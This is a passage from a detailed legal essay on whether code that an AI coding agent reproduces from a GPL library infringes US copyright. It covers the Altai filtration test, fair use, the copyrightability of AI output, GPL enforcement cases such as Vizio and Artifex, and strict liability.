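The best evidence for independent creation would be a model that had never trained on the library and produced the same lines from the same request. Researchers already make this kind of comparison when they measure memorisation. Outside developers would struggle to do so because they can't retrain a vendor's model without the library. They would more likely point to the same lines in other programs, written before the library or by people with no connection to it.

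Copying is harder to prove when a model trains on another model's output, because the new model may never have processed the library itself, only code that the older model wrote after training on it. Mukherjee and Chang propose that if a court finds the first model's training unlawful, it should presume that later models derived mainly from that model are tainted too, unless their developers prove otherwise. The presumption would apply even if nobody could point to a similar passage in the output. Courts have been moving the other way. Whitford (2026), in *US judges stay true to ‘substantial similarity’ test*, reported that judges still require owners to plausibly allege substantial similarity before a claim over AI output can proceed.

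### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

After proving copying, the copyright owner must show that the copied material includes protected expression. This is difficult with code because a program's text also performs a function, and section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any procedure, process, system or method of operation from copyright.

After Computer Associates sued, Altai had eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR rewrite the copied parts. Computer Associates argued that the new version, OSCAR 3.5, still had the structure of ADAPTER even though almost none of the lines matched. Walker accepted that copyright can protect structure, since a plagiarist could otherwise escape by making trivial changes to the wording. He set out a three-step test to decide how much of the structure it protects.

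The court's first step is abstraction. It breaks the original program down into levels, from individual instructions, through groups of instructions and the connections between them, up to the program's overall purpose, because a program contains ideas at many levels. An earlier decision, *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), had treated a program's overall purpose as its one idea and everything not necessary for that purpose as expression. By that reasoning, the idea of a program for dental laboratories was running a dental laboratory efficiently, and copyright could protect nearly every choice inside the program.

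In the filtration step, the court removes unprotected material at each level. Code drops out for one of three reasons:

- It is the only workable way, or one of very few, to carry out an idea. Lawyers say that the expression has "merged" with the idea, because protecting the expression would give its owner a monopoly on the idea. Walker extended this to cases where many versions are possible in theory but only one or two are efficient.
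- Something outside the program dictates it. Examples include the design of the computer, the need to work with other programs, the demands of the customer's industry, and widely accepted programming practice.
- It comes from the public domain, meaning that nobody holds copyright in it.

In the last step, comparison, the court checks whether the defendant copied any of the remaining expression and how important the copied part is to the original program. The trial judge in *Altai* had filtered OSCAR, the later program. Walker held that he should have filtered the original, because a defendant's own additions are irrelevant and can make the copying of a small but vital part look trivial.

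Under the test, OSCAR 3.5 had almost no protected material in common with Computer Associates' ADAPTER. Virtually none of the code was identical. Both programs used similar operating system services, but the operating system and the connected applications determined which services they needed. Their organisational charts matched because anyone familiar with such programs would have drawn them that way. A few lists of parameters (the information passed between parts of a program) and macros (single instructions that set off a series of operations) resembled protected elements of ADAPTER, but they contributed too little to the whole program to amount to infringement.

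The court designed the test for structure, and Digital Law Online, a treatise by one of the computer scientists who filed a brief on how to apply the test, limits it to non-literal copying. The 48 lines in the test case match word for word, but the exclusions still apply to them. *Altai* relies on a 1970s commission that advised Congress on software copyright and concluded that even exact instructions may be copied when they are the only and essential means of accomplishing a task.

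The three-step test is imprecise. Butler (1992), in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright*, complained that it failed to establish a coherent doctrine, and Walker admitted that the limits of protection for program structure were "not completely clear". Because ordinary readers cannot tell routine code from inventive code, he allowed judges to rely on expert witnesses, so the outcome can depend on which expert the judge believes.

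### Filtering the 60-line function

Suppose that the function in the test case downloads a file from one of several servers and tries again if a server fails. The 48 matching lines might divide as follows:

| Matching lines | What they do | After filtration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Open a connection, send a request and read the reply through the language's standard library | Drop out, because the standard library fixes how to call it |
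| 8 | Check the numeric error codes that web servers return | Drop out, because a web standard fixes the codes |
| 7 | Double the waiting time after each failure | Drop out, as a common technique written in the plainest way |
| 5 | Compute a checksum to detect damaged files, in code the library's author took from a public-domain collection | Drop out, because the author does not own them |
| 18 | Choose the next server by a scoring scheme of the author's own, with unusual names, groupings and comments | Remain |

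Lawyers would contest several of these rows. Philip Greenspun, a programmer who has written about the *Altai* test, observes that "widely accepted programming practices" will give lawyers and experts plenty to argue about. The owner might argue that ten ordinary calls in an unusual order show creative choice. The company might argue that the scoring scheme is a method, and therefore free to all. That is true, so a programmer who learned how the scheme worked could use the same scores in new code. But the agent also reproduced the way the author named, divided and explained those 18 lines, which he could have done in many other ways.

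The public-domain row does not cover code just because it is on GitHub. Publishing code there does not give up the copyright in it, even though *Altai*'s mention of program elements that reached the public domain through "freely accessible program exchanges" sounds like a description of GitHub. If the five checksum lines had come from another open-source project instead, the library's author still could not sue over them, but the other project's author might.

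The court would then compare the 18 remaining lines with the library. They make up only 0.09% of its 20,000 lines, but a court could still find them important if the scoring scheme is the reason people use the library. It doesn't matter that the company's own product has a million lines, because the comparison is with the work it copied from. On these facts the owner has a good but not certain claim.

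If the library simply tried the servers in order, and filtration left three lines, with two odd variable names and a comment, the company would probably win. Courts excuse copying a small and insignificant part of a work, and the court in *Altai* treated the leftover parameter lists similarly.

No fixed number of lines is safe to copy. In Oracle's lawsuit against Google over the Android operating system, a jury found in 2012 that Google had infringed by copying rangeCheck, a nine-line function that checks whether a range of positions fits within a list. Oracle's Java software had millions of lines, and any competent programmer could have written rangeCheck in minutes. An appeals court upheld the finding in 2014, but Oracle received nothing for it because the two companies had agreed on damages of zero. A software company that receives a demand over a few copied lines may reasonably decide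 that replacing them is cheaper than finding out whether they infringe.

The features that make copying easy to prove also tend to make it unlawful. Peculiar names and arbitrary groupings are good evidence that a passage came from a particular library, and they are also what remains after a court filters out the elements that copyright doesn't protect. Routine code is poor evidence of copying and has little protection. So if a developer could not have recognised his agent's output as somebody's work, often nobody can sue over it. The main exception is a distinctive passage that looks ordinary to someone who does not know the original.

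### Derivative works and translation

The Copyright Act defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works", and its examples include translations and abridgements. Courts have read "based upon" to require that the new work incorporate some of the old work's protected expression, although a literal reading could cover every program whose writer learned something from an earlier one.

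Learning from a program therefore does not by itself make new code a derivative work. A student who reads the library, understands why it scores servers and writes a different scorer has taken only an idea. The same limit applies to models. In 2023, a federal judge in California rejected the theory, brought by authors in *Kadrey v. Meta*, that everything a language model writes is a derivative work of the books it trained on. The authors would have had to show that particular output incorporated part of their books.

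Code can infringe without being a word-for-word copy. Sena Evren, who writes a newsletter on the law of AI products, gives "substantial verbatim reproduction" as the legal standard for infringing GPL code. That standard is too narrow, because the court in *Altai* accepted that a program's structure can be protected and dismissed the claim only after filtering out the unprotected elements. It is still a fair guide to where most of the risk lies, because filtering removes so much of a typical program's structure.

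Translation is the clearest way to infringe without keeping a single line. If an agent converts the library's function from Python to Rust one statement at a time, every line changes and a text search finds no match. But the order of the steps, the division into parts, the names and the comments can all survive, and some of these are the author's expression. The defendants in *Whelan* lost after producing a BASIC version of a dental laboratory program written in EDL. *Altai* rejected *Whelan*'s broad test, so a court today would filter out more of the structure, but neither decision treats a change of programming language as a defence.

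The material the agent worked from matters. An agent told to port the Python file in its context is translating it. An agent given only a description, such as "download from the fastest server and retry on failure", is implementing an idea, unless the model draws on a memorised version. Both sessions could produce similar Rust code, but the logs would show whether the agent had been given the Python file.

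Functions that a model reproduces in different words but with the same behaviour, like those that Meeus and colleagues found, are harder to classify. They risk infringing only where they also carry over the original's distinctive arrangement or wording, because behaviour is part of the method, which copyright does not protect. An owner would have to find that arrangement and then persuade a court that some of it remained after filtration.

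For a company that ships GPLv2 code, the difference between a copy and a derivative work matters little in practice, because the licence's duties apply to both.

### Fair use of training material and of output

Copying protected expression is lawful if it is fair use. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

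Fair use has to be assessed separately for the vendor, which copied the library to train a model, and the developer, which copied 48 lines into a product. A ruling that the vendor's training was fair use would not permit the developer to distribute those lines. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but the plaintiffs had not alleged that the model gave users infringing copies. Conversely, a ruling that training was not fair use would not make unrelated output a copy of the library.

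*Google v. Oracle* is the Supreme Court's main decision on fair use of code. Google copied about 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, which names and organises the functions that programmers call. It did so to let people who knew Java write programs for Android phones without learning new names. Google wrote its own implementing code, which carries out each function. In 2021 the court assumed that copyright covered the declaring code and held, by six votes to two, that Google's use was fair.

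That result does little to help the developer in the test case. His 18 lines are implementing code, and Google wrote its own implementing code. Programmers don't need those lines to use their existing skills, and the lines do the same job in his product as in the library. The owner of a free library can also lose sales. Some owners offer the same code free under the GPL and for a fee under a commercial licence, so they lose a sale when a developer puts the code in a closed product without paying.

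*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, decided on September 29, 2026, makes his position worse. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls it the first US appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use. ROSS was building a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, and needed example questions paired with good and bad answers. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of the questions from the headnotes on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors write these short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the Third Circuit that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that copying 2,243 of them was not fair use. ROSS did not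 dispute on appeal that its contractor's copying counted as its own.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court assessed the finished product rather than the training step. Both companies used the headnotes to help people find law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS cited *Google v. Oracle* and other software cases, but the court read them as permitting copying that was necessary to reach functional elements or make programs work together. ROSS could have written its own questions from some ten million free opinions, but used the headnotes because they were easier. The trial judge had made the same distinction in 2025, finding that ROSS could have created everything it took, or hired someone to create it (LawNext, *Federal Judge Rules Legal Research Startup ROSS Infringed Westlaw's Copyrights*, 2025).

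This reasoning applies better to the developer's copying than to the training of his agent. The agent could have written a different scoring scheme instead of reproducing an existing one, and the copy saves effort without making anything compatible. The case is a weaker guide to training. Montgomery-Reeves noted that the ROSS system was not generative and only returned passages from existing opinions, and ROSS openly hoped to replace Westlaw. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the decision threatens generative AI companies anyway. But a coding model serves many purposes besides replacing the libraries it trained on, so its vendor has an argument about purpose that ROSS lacked.

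The ruling may also affect filtration. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong. There are few ways to restate a point of law accurately in a headnote, much as there are few efficient ways to code a programming task. If judges become reluctant to find merger in short functional texts, more than 18 of the 48 lines could remain protected after filtration. But the court was considering summaries of law, and *Altai* recognises separate reasons for finding merger in code, such as efficiency.

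### The argument that AI output has no copyright

Some developers avoid these questions with a simpler argument. They say that nobody owns what an AI writes, so nobody can attach conditions to AI-written code. The first claim has good support in American law.

The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025 that an author must be human. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which, as Evren points out, leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. The case offers little guidance on works a person makes with an AI, since Thaler claimed no creative contribution of his own, and it did not involve software.

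The Copyright Office went further in its January 2025 report on copyrightability. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code*, by the Free Software Foundation Europe, summarises the office's position. Prompts alone do not make someone the author, because they convey ideas and the system decides how to express them. Revising a prompt many times doesn't change this, since the result of each attempt is still left to chance. A person can still have copyright in text they wrote and fed into the system, if it remains recognisable in the output, and in their own changes to the output or creative arrangement of it.

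*Allen v. Perlmutter* tests that position. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture and then edited it in Photoshop. The office accepted the edits as human work but refused to register the parts the AI had generated. Allen sued, and according to Evren, the court had not ruled as of spring 2026. If he wins, developers who closely direct an agent could more easily claim copyright in its code. Under the office's present view, Reymont's supervision of his agents would probably not have made him the author of the OCaml patch.

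Not everyone thinks the law on copyright in AI-generated code is settled. In *AI has no copyright?*, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz (2026) notes that the well-known refusals to recognise copyright in AI output all come from the United States. He also points out that if AI-generated code has no copyright, much of a very profitable industry's output is in the public domain, since Google alone reported this year that AI generates 75% of its new code. The inconvenience of that outcome doesn't make it legally wrong, but it gives courts a reason to be generous about how much human direction is enough for copyright.

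The developers' conclusion does not follow even if the Copyright Office is right in every detail, because *Thaler* and the 2025 report concern whether generated material gets a new copyright. They do not affect copyrights that already exist in the material. Photocopying a novel gives nobody a new copyright, but the photocopy is still a copy of the novel. Similarly, the library's author owned the 18 lines before the model trained on them and still owns them now.

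Section 103 of the Copyright Act applies the same separation to human adapters. The copyright in a derivative work covers only what the new author added, and it "does not imply any exclusive right in the preexisting material". The new copyright leaves the scope, length and ownership of the older one unchanged. Since even a human translator's creative work cannot weaken the original author's rights, an agent's uncopyrightable additions cannot weaken them either.

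Section 103 also denies copyright to any part of a work that uses someone else's material unlawfully. In a 1989 case, Timothy Anderson had written a proposal for a fourth *Rocky* film using Sylvester Stallone's characters without permission. When he sued over the finished film, the court held that no part of his proposal was protected by copyright. A developer who spends a week improving the copied scoring scheme by hand may likewise have no copyright in those improvements.

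The argument is strong only when an AI also wrote the original, because the owner then cannot prove a valid copyright. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source, and a developer used an AI tool to rewrite it all in Python. Anthropic sent takedown notices for copies of the leaked code. But its lead engineer had said that Claude wrote all of his recent contributions, and Evren notes that no court has decided whether the company's claims are valid. The library in the test case could have the same problem. If its author had an agent generate the scoring scheme and accepted it unchanged, he would have no copyright in the 18 lines, and the GPL notice at the top of the file would not create one.

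### Licensing code that nobody wrote

Only someone with the right to refuse permission can grant a licence. FSFE therefore concludes that nobody has the right to attach licence terms, including copyleft terms, to code without copyright. If the generated parts of a GPL project have no copyright, a company could put them into a closed product and keep its source secret, and the project could not use copyright to stop it. A project under the MIT licence would lose less, since that licence allows closed products anyway, but it could not enforce the notice requirement for its generated parts.

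Projects do not lose all copyright protection by accepting generated code. In its decision on the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Copyright Office denied protection to images from the AI system Midjourney but protected the human author's text and her arrangement of text and images. FSFE applies this to software and advises developers to design the structure of their programs themselves. A competitor who copied the whole program would then be copying a human arrangement, though filtration would exclude any part of it dictated by efficiency or compatibility. Copying a single generated function would still not infringe copyright.

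A project that wants to enforce its licence therefore has to know which lines people wrote. If it kept no record of where its code came from, it may be unable to prove that it owns the code somebody took, just as a developer without such a record is left unsure whether he has copied someone's work.

The company in the test case might release its 60-line function under the MIT licence, believing that nobody owned it. Thirty of the matching lines are free to use because filtration removed them. The 12 lines the agent added are probably free as well, unless the developer reworked them. If they are, the MIT licence gives users no new rights in those 42 lines. The company cannot license the other 18, so a user who relied on the MIT notice would still need permission from the library's author, who has offered it only under the GPL.

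## Whether a licence binds someone who never saw it

The developer in the test case can object that he never agreed to the GPL. He has not read it, nobody showed it to him, and people do not normally owe duties under an agreement they have never heard of. All of this may be true, but it does not answer the library owner's argument:

1. Copying or distributing protected code requires the owner's permission.
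2. The GPL is the only permission this owner has offered.
3. The developer did not accept the GPL.

He therefore had no permission and infringed the copyright. His plea of ignorance helps the owner because it is evidence for the third premise.

The GPL contains the same argument. Under section 5 of GPLv2, nobody has to accept the licence, but "nothing else grants you permission to modify or distribute the Program". Under section 9 of GPLv3, people can receive and run a program without accepting the licence, but modifying it or passing it on would "infringe copyright if you do not accept this License". Both sections treat modifying or distributing the program as a sign of acceptance.

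These clauses only describe copyright law, and the developer would be in the same position without them. Suppose a farmer's sign allows walkers to cross his field if they keep their dogs on a lead. A walker who comes through the hedge with a loose dog never agreed to the sign, but he has no other right to be in the field. If his dog were on a lead, he would have the farmer's permission even without knowing about it. An open-source licence also covers people who have never read it, provided they meet its conditions, but people rarely meet a notice requirement by accident.

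### Code that needs no permission, or comes with another one

The first premise fails for code that copyright does not protect, such as the 30 matching lines excluded at the filtration step. A contract can sometimes restrict unprotected material. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings even though it assumed the listings had no copyright. But the software had shown Matthew Zeidenberg the terms on screen and required him to accept them before he could continue, whereas the developer accepted no terms.

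Fair use would also defeat the first premise, but the developer has a weak case for it.

The second premise fails if the owner gave some other permission. The company may have bought a commercial licence to the library, which is worth checking before arguing about the GPL. Courts also sometimes infer a licence from the owner's conduct. In *Effects Associates v. Cohen* (1990), a film-maker ordered special-effects footage for a horror film, and the effects company made and delivered it. The court inferred permission to use the footage although the parties had written nothing down. A broad permission is much harder to infer when the owner published his code under the GPL, because he stated which permission he was giving.

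*Field v. Google* (2006) offers a better argument for an implied licence. Blake Field knew how to tell Google not to store copies of his web pages but chose not to, and a federal judge in Nevada held that he had impliedly allowed the copies. An AI vendor might make the same argument about an owner who left his code open to automated collection. Even if that argument covered training, it would not necessarily allow the vendor's customers to sell the owner's code in closed products. Similarly, GitHub's terms of service require people who publish code there to let other users view and copy it through the site's own functions, but shipping it in a product requires a separate licence.

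Someone may also have removed the terms before the code reached the developer. Suppose a blogger copied the function from the library and replaced its GPL header with an MIT notice, and the agent read the blog. The developer may have relied on the MIT notice in good faith, but the blogger could not grant rights he did not have. A vendor whose terms assign the customer all rights in the output cannot do so either.

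The blogger could not withdraw the GPL's permission either. Under section 6 of GPLv2, each person who receives the program automatically receives a licence from the original licensor. Under section 4, people who got their copies from a violator keep their licences as long as they comply themselves. So the developer can still use the code on the GPL's terms once he learns where it came from.

### Conditions and promises

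The owner's argument depends on the GPL's terms being conditions of the permission. A licence can also contain promises, which lawyers call covenants. Someone who doesn't meet a condition has no permission and infringes copyright, while someone who breaks a covenant has breached a contract but still has permission to use the work.

The difference matters even more for a developer who never saw the licence. If the GPL gave everyone unconditional permission and asked for a promise in return, he would have the permission without having promised anything. The owner could not sue him for infringement or breach of contract.

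The leading case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project that released software for controlling model trains by computer under the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product but left out the authors' names, copyright notices and description of changes that the licence required. The trial judge treated these requirements as promises and refused to order the company to stop.

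The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, disagreed. According to Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2023), which summarises the decision, the Artistic License described its terms as conditions and allowed copying "provided that" the user met them. Under California law, that phrase usually marks a condition. The appeals court also found that open-source authors needed the restrictions to achieve their aims, including economic benefit. GPLv2 uses "provided that" for its notice and source-code requirements, and the MIT licence grants its permission "subject to" conditions, so both resemble the licence in *Jacobsen*.

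In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft while the user was away. Blizzard's terms of use banned such programs. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, held that the ban was a promise rather than a condition of the licence. Breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Players using Glider loaded the same game into memory as any other player, so they broke Blizzard's rules but did not infringe its copyright.

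A defendant could argue from *MDY* that withholding source code is not copying. The owner would answer that the defendant distributed the program, which is an exclusive right of the owner, without meeting GPLv2's condition for doing so. The owner's answer is the better reading of the words, but the point is not quite settled, because a federal judge in the Vizio litigation read *MDY* as creating a presumption that most breaches of a licence are only breaches of contract.

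### Artifex, Vizio and the contract claim

A contract requires agreement, which American courts judge by what people said and did. Conduct counts as agreement only if the person knew, or had reason to know, that the other side would take it as agreement. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court held that people who had downloaded a free program were not bound by terms they could have seen only by scrolling past the download button. The developer had even less notice than they did, because his agent's output mentioned no terms. A court would probably not treat his distribution of the product as acceptance of the GPL, despite section 5.

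The contract claim would then fail, but the infringement claim would not, because the owner can win it without proving agreement. If the developer instead said he had accepted the GPL, he would be relying on a permission whose conditions he had not met. A developer who ignored a GPL header on his screen would be in a worse position, because he had reason to know about the terms and the owner might win on both claims.

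The defendant in *Artifex v. Hancom* could not plead ignorance of the licence. Artifex offered its Ghostscript software, which processes PDF files, either under the GPL or for a fee. Hancom, a South Korean software company, put Ghostscript in its own products without paying or releasing the products' source code. In April 2017, a federal judge in California let Artifex's contract claim go ahead, partly because Hancom had stated publicly that it used Ghostscript under the GPL. The companies settled later that year.

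Hancom had also argued that the Copyright Act displaced the contract claim. Section 301 of the Act bars state-law claims that merely duplicate copyright, a rule called preemption, so a contract claim needs an extra element to survive. The judge found one in Hancom's failure to disclose its source code, since copyright law does not itself require anyone to publish source code. After the appeal in *Jacobsen*, by contrast, the trial judge dismissed the contract claim because the promise amounted to little more than a promise not to infringe. A contract claim over a missing notice may therefore be weaker than one over missing source code, although contract claims remain in the suit over GitHub Copilot.

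*Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio* tests whether a customer can bring the contract claim. The Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, bought a Vizio smart television that contained Linux and other software under GPLv2 and the LGPL. It requested the source code, found Vizio's answers inadequate and sued in October 2021. It claims that Vizio accepted the GPL by distributing the software, and that the GPL was meant to benefit the people who receive the software. It does not rely on any copyright of its own.

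In December 2023, Judge Sandy Leal refused to dismiss the claim. She followed *Artifex* on preemption and noted that copyright owners have little economic reason to enforce the source-code requirement, because they would bear the cost while the televisions' buyers would get the benefit. But she did not rule that buyers can sue, because the evidence conflicted about what the GPL's publisher, the Free Software Foundation, intended. A later declaration from its executive director supporting enforcement by third parties did not remove the earlier statements against such enforcement.

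The Conservancy also has a simpler argument. A menu on the television stated that the product "may contain" GPL software and offered the applicable source code on request, for a fee to cover costs. A Conservancy staff member asked Vizio for the code in a live chat. In Orange County Superior Court's *Tentative Rulings*, Leal was inclined to hold that this offer and request had created a direct contract. The ruling came out on the morning of a hearing in December 2025 and was not final, as the Conservancy itself explained.

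According to *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Baker Botts, she had concluded by February 2026 that a jury must decide both arguments. The parties disagreed about who made the request and when. The law firm gave August 2026 as the trial date. Software Freedom Conservancy's page, last updated in February, lists a trial in late 2026.

Even if the Conservancy won completely, the test-case developer would not be bound by a contract he never agreed to. But the menu does show a risk for his company. Many products carry a general notice offering the source code of any GPL software inside. If his company's product does, a customer could argue that the offer covers the 48 lines too, even though nobody at the company knew they were there when it made the offer.

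### Losing the licence and getting it back

Under section 4 of GPLv2, anyone who copies, modifies or distributes the program outside the licence's terms automatically loses their rights under it. The owner doesn't have to send a warning, and the violator's state of mind makes no difference. GPLv2 has no procedure for getting the rights back. On a cautious reading, the violator needs forgiveness from every copyright holder, and a large project may have hundreds. Some lawyers think a violator can get a new licence under section 6 by downloading a new copy, but it would be risky for a company to rely on that.

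GPLv3 keeps the automatic loss and adds two ways to undo it in section 8:

- A violator who stops gets the licence back provisionally. It becomes permanent if the copyright holder sends no notice of the violation within 60 days of the date it stopped.
- A violator who receives a notice gets the licence back permanently by curing the violation within 30 days. This works only for the first notice from that copyright holder, counting notices about any of their works.

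If the test-case library were under GPLv3 and the company stopped shipping the copied lines on March 3, the owner would have until early May to object. If the owner's first notice arrived on March 10, the company would have until April 9 to fix the violation. The deadlines would be the same whether or not anyone at the company had known about the library before March. Section 8 does not expressly cancel claims over copies already sold.

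The actual library is under GPLv2, so the company has no automatic right to these cure periods, but it may still get them. Many GPLv2 projects let users choose "any later version" of the licence, which includes GPLv3. In 2017, Red Hat, IBM, Google and Facebook promised to apply GPLv3's cure periods to their GPLv2 code, and many Linux developers made a similar promise. The MIT licence has no termination clause, so a company that adds the missing notice can rely on the permission from then on.

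Fixing the breach quickly helps the company more than pleading ignorance, which doesn't give it permission to use the code. Complying with the licence can restore that permission, and removing the code can make it unnecessary. Once the copyright owner's letter arrives, the company can no longer truthfully plead ignorance, and it infringes knowingly if it keeps shipping the code.

Early GPL disputes show that correcting a violation can help settle a claim. In September 2007, two developers of BusyBox, a set of small Linux tools, sued Monsoon Multimedia in what was probably the first American lawsuit over the GPL. They settled about a month later, when Monsoon agreed to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer, tell earlier customers about their rights and pay an undisclosed sum.

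### What a court would order

In an infringement case, a court can order the company to stop distributing the copied code, award damages, and have infringing copies seized or destroyed. To get an order to stop, the owner must show harm that money cannot repair, and the court weighs the hardship to each side. This test comes from a patent case, *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), and courts also apply it to copyright. Jacobsen won his appeal, but in 2009 the trial judge again refused him a preliminary order because he had not proved actual harm. Katzer later settled for $100,000 and agreed to a permanent ban on using the project's code. A company that has already replaced the 48 lines can also argue that an order is unnecessary.

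A company that ignores the lawsuit can expect much worse. In 2010, after Westinghouse Digital Electronics stopped defending another BusyBox case, a federal judge in New York barred it from distributing the software, awarded damages and ordered it to hand over its remaining infringing televisions. The judge did not order it to publish its source code.

In an infringement case, the owner's complaint is that the company had no licence, so the court has no licence duty to enforce. It would not force the company to release its whole product, although developers often fear that a few GPL lines will have this effect. In the Vizio case, Leal described an order to provide source code as "a remedy that is not available under the Copyright Act". The company may still choose to publish its code to keep the copied lines, or agree to do so in a settlement.

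A contract claim could lead to an order to publish source code, because courts can make a party perform its promise when money would be an inadequate remedy. The Conservancy wants such an order against Vizio, and Baker Botts considers one possible because the Conservancy would struggle to prove a financial loss. The trial may also clarify how much of the proprietary code linked to a GPLv2 program the source-code duty covers. The test-case company made no comparable promise, unless a general notice in its product counts as one. Even if it does, a judge could reasonably decide that 18 protected lines do not justify making the company publish a million, particularly if it could replace those 18 in an afternoon.

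## What not knowing changes in United States copyright law

A developer who unknowingly copies protected code still infringes the copyright. In the United States, his ignorance mainly affects how much he has to pay, and in many open-source cases it doesn't change the amount.

### Strict liability

Section 501(a) of the Copyright Act makes anyone who violates one of the owner's exclusive rights an infringer (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*). The owner does not have to prove knowledge, intent or carelessness, so lawyers call this strict liability. It applies to direct infringers, the people who do the copying or distributing themselves. Since March 2026, people who contribute to someone else's infringement have been liable only if they intended others to infringe, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*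 (2026).

The usual authority for strict liability is *Buck v. Jewell-LaSalle* (1931), in which the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that "Intention to infringe is not essential under the Act." A hotel had played radio broadcasts to its guests, including songs that the station had no licence to play. The hotel could not choose the songs, but the court compared it to a business that hires an orchestra, lets the players pick the music and takes the risk that some of it infringes. A company that asks an agent for a function is in a similar position, because it wants the code for its own product and lets the agent choose the lines.

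The legal scholar R. Anthony Reese explains in *Innocent Infringement in U.S. Copyright Law* (2007) that American law used to protect unknowing infringers better. Until 1909, sellers of infringing copies were liable only if they knew that the copies infringed. Authors also had to register a work, deposit a copy and give public notice of their claim to get copyright. Surviving records from seven states show fewer than 800 registrations between 1790 and 1800, when American printers produced more than 15,000 titles. Most printed matter was free to copy, and the rest usually carried a copyright notice. Nearly all of these safeguards disappeared between 1909 and 1989, mostly for reasons unrelated to innocent infringers.

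The developer's best argument against strict liability comes from Learned Hand's dissent in *De Acosta v. Brown* (1944). Mercedes de Acosta had invented a lover for Clara Barton in a screenplay, and Beth Brown copied him into a biography. *Cosmopolitan* printed extracts from Brown's book, believing the work was her own. Hand agreed that the magazine had copied de Acosta, because copying a copy also copies the original. But he thought that a publisher who reasonably takes a copy for an original should not owe damages. He compared this to a man who carries off someone else's watch in his own bag. The man has not wrongfully taken the watch if he had no reason to know it was in the bag, though believing that the watch was his would not excuse him.

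The other two judges held the magazine liable. The editor had relied only on Brown's assurances and reputation, and Judge Clark wrote that copyright would be worth little if a publisher could avoid damages by "merely refraining from making inquiry". Clark's point applies well to the 48 matching lines in the test case, which an ordinary filter could have found. Hand's worry that no amount of care would protect a publisher applies better to a memorised function that the model has restructured beyond what any scanner can trace.

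Some scholars want to replace strict liability with a negligence rule, under which only careless copiers would be liable. Goold (2021), in *Moral Reflections on Strict Liability in Copyright*, proposes doing this through changes to the fair use doctrine. *A Radical Restructuring* (2020) also favours negligence, and notes that the publisher Palgrave Macmillan apologises in many of its books for accidental infringement "where copyright has proved untraceable". The apology does not protect Palgrave from liability today. Under a negligence rule, the test-case company would probably still be liable for 48 verbatim lines, but not for a copy that no reasonable check could have found. The library's author would then bear the loss from that copy, although the company chose to use the agent and profited from its work.

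### George Harrison's unconscious copying

The best-known case of unknowing infringement concerns "My Sweet Lord", which George Harrison, formerly of the Beatles, released in 1970. The owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, sued him. Both songs repeat one short musical phrase four times and then repeat another, with the same extra note in the same place. Harrison's own expert witness said he had never come across that sequence anywhere else.

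Owen (1976), in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, held Harrison liable for copying "He's So Fine", although he found that Harrison had not done so deliberately. Harrison testified that the song began backstage in Copenhagen, where he sang "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" over two chords. The tune took its final form in a London studio with the singer Billy Preston, and Harrison could not say which of them had come up with the important notes. Owen concluded that neither man had realised he was using the older song. Harrison had tried various combinations and kept one that pleased him, because "his subconscious knew it already had worked". He was still liable because he had known "He's So Fine", which spent seven weeks among England's top hits, and his tune was practically the same.

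### Whether a model's memory counts as its user's

The library's owner could argue that the agent's model played the same role as Harrison's subconscious. It took in a work, kept part of it, and later reproduced that part without anyone recognising it. The developer then accepted the result because it worked. It did not matter to Owen that Preston might have supplied some of the notes, so the forgotten memory need not have been Harrison's alone. And if an agent's memory never counted against its user, a company could collect near-copies of public libraries and answer every claim by saying that its staff had never read the originals.

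But Harrison and Preston had both known the song. In *ABKCO Music v. Harrisongs Music* (1983), the appeals court explained that the finding against Harrison rested on the similarity of the songs and his access to the earlier one. The developer in the test case has never come across the library. If a model's training counted as its user's memory, a court would have to treat everyone who uses a popular agent as having read most of the public code on the internet. Access would then be almost useless for telling who had probably copied. A musician may also notice that a tune seems familiar and ask a colleague about it, but a developer will not recognise code he has never read.

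The copyright owner does not need the comparison with Harrison if he can prove that the lines passed from the library through the model into the product. The developer has then used a copy, and he is liable under the majority's rule in *De Acosta* regardless of what he remembers. The comparison matters when the only evidence is that the model trained on the library and the code looks similar. Even then, courts can treat the training as evidence of how the lines could have reached the agent, without treating the developer as having read the library.

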